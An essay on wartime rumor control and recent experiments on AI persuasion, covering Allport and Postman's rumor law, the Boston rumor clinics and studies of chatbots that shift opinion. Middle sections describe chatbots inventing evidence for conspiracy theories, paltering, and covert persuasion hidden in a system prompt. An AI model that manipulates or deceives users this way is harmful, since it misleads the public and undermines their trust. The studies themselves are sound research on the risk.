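# Organized Rumor Control and What It Implies for Defending the Public Against AI Persuasion

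## What rumor control is and how its success is measured

Rumor control is an organized effort to collect rumors and limit their spread or people's belief in them. Newspapers, governments and psychologists have run such efforts since 1942, just after the United States entered the Second World War, when officials worried that false stories about losses, allies and minorities would damage morale. The usual method is refutation, which means telling people that a claim is false, and why, after it has begun to circulate. A later method, inoculation, tries to build people's resistance before they encounter the claim. Both methods have drawn new attention because language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now argue individually with very large numbers of people.

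A rumor is a claim that spreads from person to person without verification, and it may be true or false. In the week after the atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima, people passed around rival explanations of what had happened. *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends* (DiFonzo and Bordia, 2007) reports that one explanation was that the Allies had used a fine mist of gasoline, and another was that the energy came from splitting small particles. The second was correct, but both were rumors because the people repeating them had no secure evidence.

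Scholars disagree about how often that happens. In *The Basic Psychology of Rumor*, the psychologists Allport and Postman (1945) argued that retelling distorts a report so badly that nobody should give a rumor any credence. In their experiments, volunteers passed a description of a picture from one person to the next, and about 70 percent of the details vanished within five or six retellings. But the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, in his encyclopedia entry *Rumor*, cited a study of American soldiers in the South Pacific, where many reports grew more accurate as they spread. Men in danger checked what they heard and stopped listening to people who had misled them. Anyone who runs rumor control therefore has to find out whether a rumor is true before answering it.

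The hardest cases are belief-congruent falsehoods, which are false claims that fit what the hearer already believes, fears or resents. The same story can be congruent for one hearer and absurd to another. During the war, many white Southerners repeated that Black cooks and maids were joining "Eleanor Clubs" and planning, at Eleanor Roosevelt's urging, to walk off the job. The story suited employers who already resented the first lady and feared losing their servants. Fine (2007), in *Rumor, Trust and Civil Society*, calls such claims "too good to be false" and notes that people who concede that a particular story is wrong may still believe in the larger truth they see behind it.

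Allport and Postman observed this fitting process in the laboratory. One of their pictures showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man. In more than half of the chains of retelling, the last version had the razor in the Black man's hand. They cautioned that a familiar stereotype would be enough to produce the switch, even without hatred.

### Fear, wish and wedge rumors

Robert Knapp, a student of Allport's who worked with the Massachusetts Committee on Public Safety, sorted wartime rumors into three kinds by the feeling they expressed. Fear rumors, which he called bogies, expressed dread. When a coal ship sank by accident near the Cape Cod Canal, New Englanders turned the event into the torpedoing of an American vessel with thousands of nurses aboard. Wish rumors, or pipe dreams, expressed hope, such as the story that Japan had so little oil left that the war would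 soon end. Wedge rumors expressed hostility to a group and divided people: Jews were dodging the draft, or Russians were greasing their guns with butter that America had sent them. (The Office of War Information, the government's wartime information agency, used five classes of its own and called the wedge kind "hate rumors".)

Allport and Postman, crediting Knapp for the count, reported how 1,000 rumors from the summer of 1942 fell into these classes. Smithsonian magazine's *World War II ‘Rumor Clinics’ Helped America Battle Wild Gossip* gives the exact shares as 65.9 percent wedge rumors, 25.4 percent fear rumors, 2 percent wish rumors and 6.7 percent other. These are shares of the rumors collected, and they do not measure how many people heard or believed each one.

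The proportions also vary with circumstances. As victory approached, Americans talked almost entirely about the end of the fighting. Wish rumors dominated in the Nigerian civil war of 1967 to 1970, according to a study cited in *How Idle is Idle Talk?* (Donovan, 2007). Still, Allport and Postman thought that most rumors, in war or peace, probably slander somebody.

If they were right, rumor control faces mostly claims that people have a motive to keep believing. A fear rumor often contains a factual question, such as how many ships were sunk, that a trusted answer can settle. Answering the factual question in a wedge rumor doesn't remove the resentment behind it. Allport and Postman observed that the rumor that Jews were evading the draft did not last long, probably because so many Jews were plainly enlisting. But the hostility remained, and when shortages came, people accused Jews of running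 the black market instead.

Allport himself later doubted, in a 1954 book, that exposing a rumor changes "any deeply rooted prejudices", and thought it might at most warn people whose prejudice was mild. Evidence that a method corrects neutral mistakes, such as a wrong belief about the nutritional value of spinach, therefore doesn't show that it would work on most of the rumors collected in 1942. Tests of the method have to include people who would like the claim to be true.

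### Importance times ambiguity

Allport and Postman also proposed what they called a basic law of rumor. Steele, Smith and McBroom (1999), in *Consumer Rumors and Corporate Communications*, quote the 1946 version: the amount of rumor in circulation varies with the importance of the subject to the people concerned, times the ambiguity of the evidence about it. In symbols,

R ~ i × a

where R is the amount of rumor, i is importance and a is ambiguity.

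Importance and ambiguity have no fixed units, so any numbers are only illustrations. Suppose importance runs from 0 to 10 and ambiguity from 0 to 1. For a family with a son in the Navy just after Pearl Harbor, importance might be 9 and ambiguity 0.8, which gives 7.2. If the government then publishes believable casualty figures and ambiguity drops to 0.2, the product falls to 1.8, although the attack matters to the family as much as before. If ambiguity drops to zero, so does the product, and the formula predicts no rumor. Because the theory multiplies the terms, it implies that neither is enough alone to produce rumor. If Allport and Postman had added them, the formula would predict plenty of rumor about a subject of importance 9 even when people had complete information.

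Because no government can make a war unimportant to the families in it, the formula also implies that rumor control should focus on reducing ambiguity, most obviously by publishing facts.

The law is well known, but the evidence for it is limited. Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, tested the importance term in a girls' school. The principal abruptly removed four students from class, and the researchers planted a rumor connecting the removals with some missing examinations. When the situation was unclear to everyone, the planted rumor spread far more if the issue was important. In other studies reviewed by Steele and colleagues, people were more willing to pass on rumors they considered unimportant, perhaps because spreading a serious story that turns out to be false can harm the teller. Shibutani concluded that the law identifies the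 important variables but that nobody has demonstrated the exact relationship.

A bigger difficulty is that people may reject the facts even when they are available. Allport and Postman collected evidence of this almost by accident. After Pearl Harbor, Navy Secretary Frank Knox issued an official report of the losses. On February 20, 1942, Allport and Postman asked about 200 college students whether the true losses were greater than the report stated, and 68 percent thought so. Three days later, President Roosevelt gave a broadcast devoted to denying the rumors. On February 25, Allport and Postman put the same question to an equivalent group. About two thirds of the students who had not heard or read the speech believed the losses were greater than reported, compared with about 44 percent of those who knew the speech.

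Allport and Postman replied by widening the meaning of ambiguity to include distrust of the news and unwillingness to accept the facts in it, as well as missing or conflicting news. Suppose two neighbors read the same casualty report, and its importance to each is 9. The first trusts the report, so ambiguity falls to 0, and so does the product of importance and ambiguity. The second thinks Washington lies, so ambiguity stays at 0.8 and the product at 7.2. Ambiguity now depends on the reader, even when the published facts are the same. If the only sign of a reader's ambiguity is that the rumor persists, the law cannot fail and no longer predicts anything, so it needs a separate measure of trust.

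Some later researchers went further, arguing that believers create the ambiguity. Donovan's leading example is the 1969 rumor that Paul McCartney had died three years earlier and been replaced by a double. McCartney was alive, so there was very little to be uncertain about, but believers introduced doubt by alleging a cover-up. Terry Ann Knopf, whose study of the American riots of 1967 to 1969 Donovan discusses, argued that a rumor turns an existing hostile belief into something that looks like a fact. Her account fits wedge rumors better than the formula does. On her view, more information comes too late because the hostility already exists.

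The formula survives as part of a longer list. University of Washington researchers who track unverified election claims still start from importance and uncertainty, as they explain in *Rumors Have Rules* (American Scientist, 2024). They score trust in official information separately, along with repetition, novelty, emotional force and several other conditions.

### The parts of a rumor-control system

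Any rumor-control system has to collect rumors, choose which ones to answer, answer them, distribute the answers and check the effect. Wartime newspapers show the first four steps clearly. Local people sent in what they had heard, and volunteer "rumor wardens" listened in places such as hair salons and cafes (*Loose Lips*, Behavioral Scientist, 2020). Editors chose the most persistent stories, reporters or wardens checked them, and the paper printed the results in a column.

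Each step can fail separately. Collection misses rumors that people will not repeat to an official or a reporter. Selection is risky because a published answer may draw attention to a rumor that was about to die out. The Washington researchers advise answering a harmful false rumor early if it looks likely to spread and ignoring one that will probably fade. A mistaken answer makes the answerer less credible when the next rumor comes. Distribution may reach only people who already doubted the rumor. Organizers have most often skipped the last step, measuring the effect, or relied on impressions. Allport and Postman conceded that it was hard to tell whether the wartime columns had reduced the spread of rumors, though they thought the public had become more "rumor conscious".

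Newspaper rumor clinics began with the Boston Herald's column in March 1942 and continued into the last years of the war. Psychologists began testing inoculation against persuasion in the early 1960s. Dozens of American cities opened telephone rumor centers in the late 1960s. The Federal Emergency Management Agency put up a coronavirus rumor page in 2020. Researchers tested defenses against persuasive chatbots in 2025 and 2026.

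### Measuring an effect

In most modern experiments, people rate a claim from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Researchers then compare the average rating of people who saw a refutation with that of people who did not. If the averages are 45 and 50, the refutation lowered belief by 5 points. This is different from a fall of 5 percentage points in the share of people who believe the claim, which is the kind of figure Allport and Postman had. A 5-point shift in the average might come from everyone moving slightly or from a few people changing their minds completely.

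Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert the shift into a standardized effect size, usually Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings vary. If it is 25, a shift of 5 points gives d = 5 / 25 = 0.2, which is conventionally considered small. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 58 percent of the people who saw the refutation would then rate the claim below the average of those who did not, compared with 50 percent if the refutation had no effect. With a standard deviation of 10, the same shift would give d = 0.5.

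A fall in belief is not always an improvement. Because rumors may be true, a campaign that teaches people to doubt everything will lower belief in false claims and do damage as well. Researchers therefore measure discernment, the gap between how far people believe true claims and how far they believe false ones. In this invented example both messages lower belief in falsehoods by 10 points:

| Group | Belief in true claims | Belief in false claims | Discernment |
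|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Message A | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Message B | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Message A helped people tell true claims from false ones, while Message B made them more skeptical of both. A study that asked only about false claims would have rated the two messages equally effective. The "rumor conscious" public of 1942 could have been better at telling true stories from false ones or just more skeptical in general, since nobody compared how far people believed each kind.

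An average drop in belief can also hide a lack of change among the people most likely to spread a rumor. Suppose 60 percent of an audience has no stake in a wedge rumor and lowers its belief rating by 10 points after a refutation, while the 40 percent who dislike the target group do not move. The average drop is 6 points, a respectable result, but the refutation has not affected the people most likely to repeat the story. A drop in belief also may not reduce circulation. Shibutani noted that bored people pass on rumors for entertainment without believing them, so belief and spread need to be measured separately.

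Comparing people who chose to read a refutation with people who didn't can make the refutation look effective when it isn't. Suppose a town has 500 skeptics, who rate a rumor at 30 on average, and 500 credulous people, who rate it at 60. A newspaper starts a column of refutations, and 400 of the skeptics read it, along with 100 of the credulous. The readers' average rating is 36 and the non-readers' is 54, so the column seems to have lowered belief by 18 points, although in this example it changed nobody's mind. In a randomized experiment, a coin toss decides who sees the column, so both groups contain roughly the same mix of skeptics and credulous people, and a difference larger than chance would produce comes from the column.

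The Pearl Harbor survey avoids part of this problem because it also measured rumor belief before the speech. If Roosevelt had persuaded nobody and trusting students had simply been more likely to tune in, the students who missed him would have been more suspicious than the student body as a whole, and their rate of rumor belief should have risen above the earlier 68 percent. It stayed at about two thirds. Self-selection alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, provided the different groups of students surveyed on the two dates were equivalent. But students were not randomly assigned to hear the speech, and those who heard it probably followed other war news during the same five days, so that news may account for some of the 24-point fall.

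## How AI persuades and what personalization adds

AI persuasion is the use of a language model to change attitudes or beliefs, in conversation or through written messages. Researchers can study it with randomized experiments, so they can measure its effects far more cleanly than those of Roosevelt's broadcast. Most of these experiments concern policies and candidates, and only a few concern false claims, which matter most for rumor control.

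### How a persuasive chatbot works

The simplest persuasive chatbot is an ordinary chatbot with extra instructions. An operator picks a language model and writes a system prompt, which users normally don't see, with instructions on what position to argue for and how. Each time the user sends a message, the model receives the system prompt and the whole conversation so far, then generates a reply. The reply can therefore address the user's latest objection even if the operator never thought of it.

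*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) includes a conversation with a chatbot instructed to argue that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at public colleges. The participant objected that the money should go to people who had followed the law. The chatbot called this a fair point, then replied that many of these students had grown up in the area and that their families often paid local taxes. The participant answered that they still weren't legal residents. The chatbot said that many of them had no legal path to follow and asked whether the participant would like to hear why, and the participant said yes. In the median conversation, the chatbot wrote 258 words and the participant about 100.

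An operator with more resources can also train the model to persuade. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers train the model on examples of the behavior they want, such as past conversations that changed people's minds. Another method adds a reward model, which predicts how much each possible reply would shift the user's opinion. The chatbot drafts a dozen or more replies at every turn, and the software sends the one predicted to shift it most.

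### Which choices make a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested these choices separately. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Each participant rated a statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging 2 to 10 rounds of messages with the model. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two rounds and still collect their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

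On average, the persuasive conditions moved opinion 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message. A month after one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The researchers estimated how much each change added to the shift in opinion:

| Change | Added shift (points out of 100) |
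|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Reward model added to open models | 2.3 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalization | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but training made a bigger difference. The two versions of GPT-4o differed mainly in the training OpenAI gave them after the initial phase, and the gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the gain the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations produced no reliable gain, but the reward model raised a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. People can therefore get a persuasive chatbot without using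 the largest models or accepting the safeguards that companies build into them.

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the AI one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. With the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible, the AI moved people 8.3 points. When told to provide facts and evidence, it moved them 10.6. Some techniques that work for human campaigners did worse than the basic instruction, including deep canvassing, in which the canvasser listens without judgment and exchanges personal stories.

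The number of claims seems to explain why some strategies persuaded more than others. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not assign the number of claims directly.

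Chatbots that made more claims also made more inaccurate ones. Overall, a fact-checking model rated 81 percent of the chatbots' claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, it rated 62 percent as accurate when the chatbot was instructed to use facts and 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had initially disagreed, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

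The falsehoods don't appear to make chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that a chatbot pushed to supply facts will eventually "run out of good ones". This is still a problem for rumor control, because listeners hear the inaccurate claims too.

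### Voters, debaters and canvassers

Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to change than opinions about most policies. Before the 2024 election, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, Nature, December 2025) assigned 2,306 Americans to chatbots that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). Chatbots that agreed with the participant had little effect.

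The same team found shifts of about 10 points among opposition voters in Canada and Poland, and of more than 10 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, compare these results with a realistic estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. But a shift in a rating is not a changed vote, and the American chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). About a third of the effect remained a month later.

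Such comparisons don't show whether a skilled person could do as well in the same setting. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with 6,923 people who had typed conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The human persuaders also included professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations.

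| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them practice against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was not statistically reliable, and the AI stayed about 4 points ahead.

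The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers restricted it to human length and speed. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words in under a second. The restriction reduced the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. This is stronger evidence for the importance of volume than the 2025 correlation, because the researchers imposed the limit themselves. It still doesn't fully isolate the effect of the claims, since shorter and slower messages differ in other ways.

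Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. Compared with a control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence, although the canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

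These effects faded within months. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, the effect on a new donation had disappeared for both. The human persuaders were at a disadvantage because they had to type, couldn't paste in prepared answers, and were strangers to the people they talked with. A friend or doctor speaking in person might do better.

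### What personalization adds

Personalization means fitting a message to data about the person receiving it, such as their age, political party or previous opinions. A chatbot can answer an objection without personalization, using only what the user has just typed.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalizing chatbots in their 2025 experiments. They put the participant's initial rating, and a written explanation of it, into the chatbot's instructions. They fine-tuned models on conversations labeled with participants' views and nine demographic and political details. They also trained a reward model to use the same information when picking replies. Together these methods added 0.43 points to the effect, and no single method in any experiment added more than 1 point. The gain is statistically reliable but less than a twentieth of the average chatbot's 9.4-point effect.

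In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested AI messages about controversial political issues on Americans. They similarly found that messages the AI customized to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. They also found no clear advantage for interactive messages. The British experiments did find one, and they are better evidence on that point because they were much larger.

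Some studies suggest that personalization matters more. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their own ideology. But Chen and colleagues point out that ratings of persuasiveness rarely correspond to how much a message changes minds.

Francesco Salvi and colleagues did measure changes in opinion in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). Participants debated either a person or GPT-4, and in some debates the opponent had basic demographic facts about them. GPT-4 with those facts was more persuasive than human opponents, while GPT-4 without them was not reliably different. This result mainly compares AI with people, although it is often cited as proof that personalization is powerful. The British experiments instead compared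 the same kinds of chatbot with and without personal data, in a much larger sample.

The best current estimate is therefore that personal data makes an argument only slightly more persuasive. But in the British experiments the researchers fixed the issue and the side, so the chatbot could only tailor its argument. A propagandist can also choose the claim, sending a story about immigrants to someone who resents them and one about vaccines to someone who distrusts drug companies. Choosing a falsehood that fits each person's existing beliefs might matter much more than rewording an argument, and the 0.43-point figure doesn't measure that effect.

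### Arguing for a falsehood

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is as good at spreading false beliefs as it is at correcting them. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. A separate check classified about 91 percent of the theories as false.

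The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed the safeguards. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the test with the standard public version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9, so the commercial safeguards made no noticeable difference. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior rose from 49 to 99 percent after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

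The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the people who heard the case against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. The case for the theory mostly persuaded people that it might have some truth to it, which is often enough for a rumor to survive.

Telling the chatbot to use only accurate arguments cut the false side's effect by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, and left the true side's effect roughly the same. In about 15 percent of conversations, the chatbot no longer argued for the theory and often ended up arguing against it. In the rest, it could still raise belief by selecting true facts and leaving out the context, which the researchers call paltering. Fact-checkers would have trouble with this because each statement may be correct.

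The instruction helps only if the operator chooses to include it, so Costello and colleagues also tested four newer models with instructions that allowed them to invent evidence. Belief in the theory rose 23.2 points after conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, 20.9 with Grok 4 and 16.1 with Gemini 3 Pro. It fell 14 points with GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory despite its instructions. Developers can evidently build a model that resists this use, but in early 2026 most leading developers had not done so.

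People's willingness to pass the theory on changed much less than their belief in it. The researchers asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. After Claude and Grok argued for the theory, the share of participants who would post in its favor rose by about 9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Gemini produced no reliable change. The posts were never published, so the study measured intentions to share.

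These experiments included only people who were uncertain, so they do not show how well AI can convince a firm skeptic or how much it can strengthen a believer's views. They also do not show how long the false belief would have lasted, because the researchers corrected it before participants left.

### Reach, attention and cost

The most alarming forecasts go beyond one chatbot talking to one person. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025), Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned about large groups of AI-run accounts that coordinate with each other, join online communities and make it look as if many ordinary people agree. Someone who hears a story from ten accounts may think it has ten sources when one operator runs them all. That would be closer to a rumor than anything in the experiments so far, but the paper doesn't measure how well the method works. Parts of it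 already exist. According to Hackenburg and colleagues in 2026, campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public.

The first argument against alarm is that persuaders must get people's attention before they can change their minds, whereas the experiments pay people to take part. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of getting that attention. In their first experiment, a chatbot conversation raised support for the tuition policy by about 5 percentage points in the longer term, so it took about 20 conversations to gain one supporter. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat, and got 55 conversations. Including about 5 cents of computing, each conversation cost $3.68 and each supporter about $74. Paying people to chat reduced the cost per supporter to $53, and recruiting them through a survey company reduced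 it to $48.

For comparison, a persuasive video shown as a YouTube advertisement cost an estimated 5 cents a view in an election season. Assuming the video has only 1 percent of its experimental effect outside the laboratory, or 0.05 percentage points, gaining one supporter would take 2,000 views and cost $100.

The comparison depends heavily on the 1 percent figure, which was the lowest guess among the 12 experts the researchers consulted. The median guess was 14 percent, at which a supporter gained through advertising would cost about $7. Chen and colleagues did not discount the chatbot's effect. If it also shrank to 14 percent of the experimental effect, the cost per supporter would rise from between $48 and $74 to between roughly $340 and $530. The estimates therefore don't establish that chatbots are cheaper.

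*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that the newest models outperformed campaign advertisements, whereas the 2025 experiments had found no such advantage. With a more persuasive chatbot, a campaign needs fewer conversations to win each supporter, but it still has to find people willing to talk. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1 for a conversation, only 73 exchanged more than one message with the chatbot.

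An operator who already controls a popular chatbot could skip the advertising and slip the argument into ordinary conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, using a general-purpose chatbot they built. After 3,160 people had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of two versions for the next eight. One version had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other was the ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of the people with the ordinary version had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

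Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the share of people who support a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the true effect could easily be zero. One open conversation moved that share by 21 points. A more sensitive measure, which combined three questions, did show a small covert effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

Much of the difference came from how rarely the policy came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen a subject connected to jobs and money and added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. Forty percent of the people in the covert group never encountered it. But exposure doesn't explain the whole difference, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many persuasive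 conversations as those with the fewest and were no more persuaded. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences mentioning the policy totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open one.

Even this restrained attempt made people in the covert group more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A less subtle example came in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. People noticed this wedge rumor at once.

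Velez and colleagues tested an argument that opposed people's existing views on basic income, a policy that takes some explaining. A rumor can fit into one sentence, and people resist a falsehood less when it matches what they already believe. A passing mention might therefore do more for a rumor than it did for basic income, though the experiment didn't test rumors. The result is good evidence that laboratory figures overstate how well covert persuasion works on policy, but weaker evidence about rumors.

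### Four differences from wartime rumor

A wartime rumor had to pass from person to person, so someone in a hair salon or cafe could hear it and write it down. A chatbot can deliver a claim privately to one user, who may never repeat it. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, belief rose a good deal while willingness to post hardly changed, so a defender who waits for a claim to appear in public may miss most of the people who have come to believe it. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could regularly send chatbots the same questions and look for changes in the answers. This should work for a widely used public chatbot but would be harder to apply to private messages from accounts the auditors don't know about.

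A wartime rumor also depended on the person repeating it, who had to invent a reply or drop the story once a newspaper had printed the facts. A chatbot instructed to defend the rumor will reply within a second or so when a user shows it the newspaper's explanation. A volunteer who joins the argument faces the same problem that defeated the debating champions, who needed a minute and a half to give a much shorter answer.

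The volume of claims AI can produce makes it much harder to choose which rumors to answer. The unrestricted AI in the 2026 experiments made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, so 27 conversations contained roughly as many claims as there were rumors in Knapp's whole collection from the summer of 1942. Many of the claims were true, but someone would have to check them to know which. At the 5 cents per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid for computing, those 27 conversations would cost $1.35.

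Finally, a chatbot makes a different case to each person, so a published refutation may address evidence that only a few of them saw. Wartime rumors also changed as people retold them, but an editor could usually recognize the same story and print one answer for everybody. Personalization adds little persuasive force, but a chatbot's arguments vary even without personal data because it replies to each user.

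## Newspaper rumor clinics, 1942 to 1945

The newspaper rumor clinics took their name from tuberculosis clinics. The first was in Boston, and most of the others copied it.

The idea for rumor clinics came largely from Frances Sweeney, a Boston journalist who campaigned against fascism and antisemitism. In February 1942 she told the Boston Herald about the antisemitic, anti-British and defeatist stories circulating in parts of the city's Irish community, and the paper called a meeting of local leaders. Gordon Allport, the Harvard psychologist who later wrote the law of rumor with Postman, asked everyone there what they had heard about the Queen Mary, a British liner serving as a troopship that had just stopped unexpectedly in Boston Harbor. According to Smithsonian magazine, one story was that the ship was carrying Black soldiers to Europe on a suicide mission. Others were that these troops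 had mutinied, that no Jews were aboard because the Army had excused them from overseas duty, and that the ship had sunk off Boston with great loss of life. All four were false, and three of them turned the unexplained stop into a story about Black or Jewish soldiers.

The column started within weeks. Mental Floss' *How 'Rumor Clinics' Fought Fake News 80 Years Ago* dates the first one to Sunday, March 1, 1942, which fits because the Herald ran the column on Sundays. The Harvard Crimson's *Faculty Members Edit Rumor Clinic*, published on March 13, described the clinic as already at work. The New England Historical Society's *The Boston Herald Rumor Clinic of World War II* puts the first column in early 1943, but that must be a mistake, because Life magazine published a photo essay on the clinic in October 1942.

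### How a rumor moved through the Boston clinic

The Herald printed the clinic's column. Robert Knapp ran a Division of Propaganda Research for the Massachusetts Committee on Public Safety, and the division supervised about 300 volunteers called morale wardens. They were bartenders, waitresses, union representatives and insurance salesmen, whose jobs let them overhear strangers.

The New England Historical Society describes how one warden, a bartender in Boston, collected a rumor. A customer offered to buy a round because his son, a soldier in Australia, had made corporal. The stranger beside him said there was nothing to celebrate, since hundreds of soldiers sent to Australia were already back in Boston, insane from bad food and terrible living conditions, and the hospitals had no room for them all. The bartender wrote the story down and sent it to the clinic.

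Official agencies supplied the rumors in the first column, and by the following Sunday readers were mailing in their own. By the third week the clinic had more than it could handle, according to the historian Cathy Faye's journal article on the clinics, which Mind Hacks' *The World War Two rumour labs* quotes at length. The clinic ignored anonymous letters. This rule presumably discouraged hoaxes, but it must also have kept out some rumors that people were ashamed to admit repeating.

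Knapp and his colleagues then chose which rumors to answer. Knapp told The Harvard Crimson that disproving every rumor was impossible and that the column aimed mostly to make the public conscious of rumors. The clinic also left out anything touching on military secrets, and it followed up none of the scores of stories it had about the whereabouts of the Queen Mary. Security concerns therefore kept the clinic away from the subjects people had the least information about, where, by Allport and Postman's own theory, rumors should have been most common.

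For the rest of the rumors, the clinic looked for someone who knew the facts, usually a local expert. A council that included the police commissioner, the state's attorney general, union representatives and the chamber of commerce checked each column before it ran. This review made the answers respectable, but the clinic could be no more accurate than its informants. The federal government had withheld the extent of the damage at Pearl Harbor for about ten weeks, so readers had some reason to question official information.

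The column always printed the rumor first, in italics, followed by the word "FACT" and the refutation in bold type. It often included an unusual feature, a comment from the psychologists on why people found the story appealing. Knapp, for instance, explained that wedge rumors spread because people determined to fight the war had too little to do in it yet and took out their frustration on a minority, much as a man scolded by his boss goes home and scolds his wife. A reader who accepted this explanation would have a reason to distrust similar stories, whatever their details.

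Factories posted the columns on bulletin boards, department stores put them in pay envelopes, laundries sent them home with customers' clean clothes, and high schools received copies. These channels could reach people who would never have read the column in the Sunday paper.

One of Sweeney's inquiries shows how much work it could take to trace a single rumor. William Harrison, a Black editor at the Herald, told her he had heard that Native American soldiers at Fort Devens, an Army post in Massachusetts, were raping and killing white people. Harrison had the story from a friend, who had it from an artist named Lawrence Kupferman. Sweeney went to see Kupferman at his studio, and he named another artist, Giglio Dante, as his source. Dante said he had heard it in a bar in the North End, Boston's Italian district, from Tom McGowan, an agent for the seamen's union. Sweeney found McGowan at the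 union's offices. He told her the rumor began when a soldier at Fort Devens complained that the Indians had no sense of humor.

So the story had passed through at least five people before it reached Sweeney, and a grumble about humor had become a report of rape and murder. The change resembles the distortions in Allport and Postman's laboratory, although the account doesn't show who changed the story. The account of its origin also depends on McGowan's word, and he had an obvious motive for making his own part sound harmless. Sweeney took her findings to the anti-Fascist editor of an Italian-language newspaper, who printed a refutation in a column like the Herald's.

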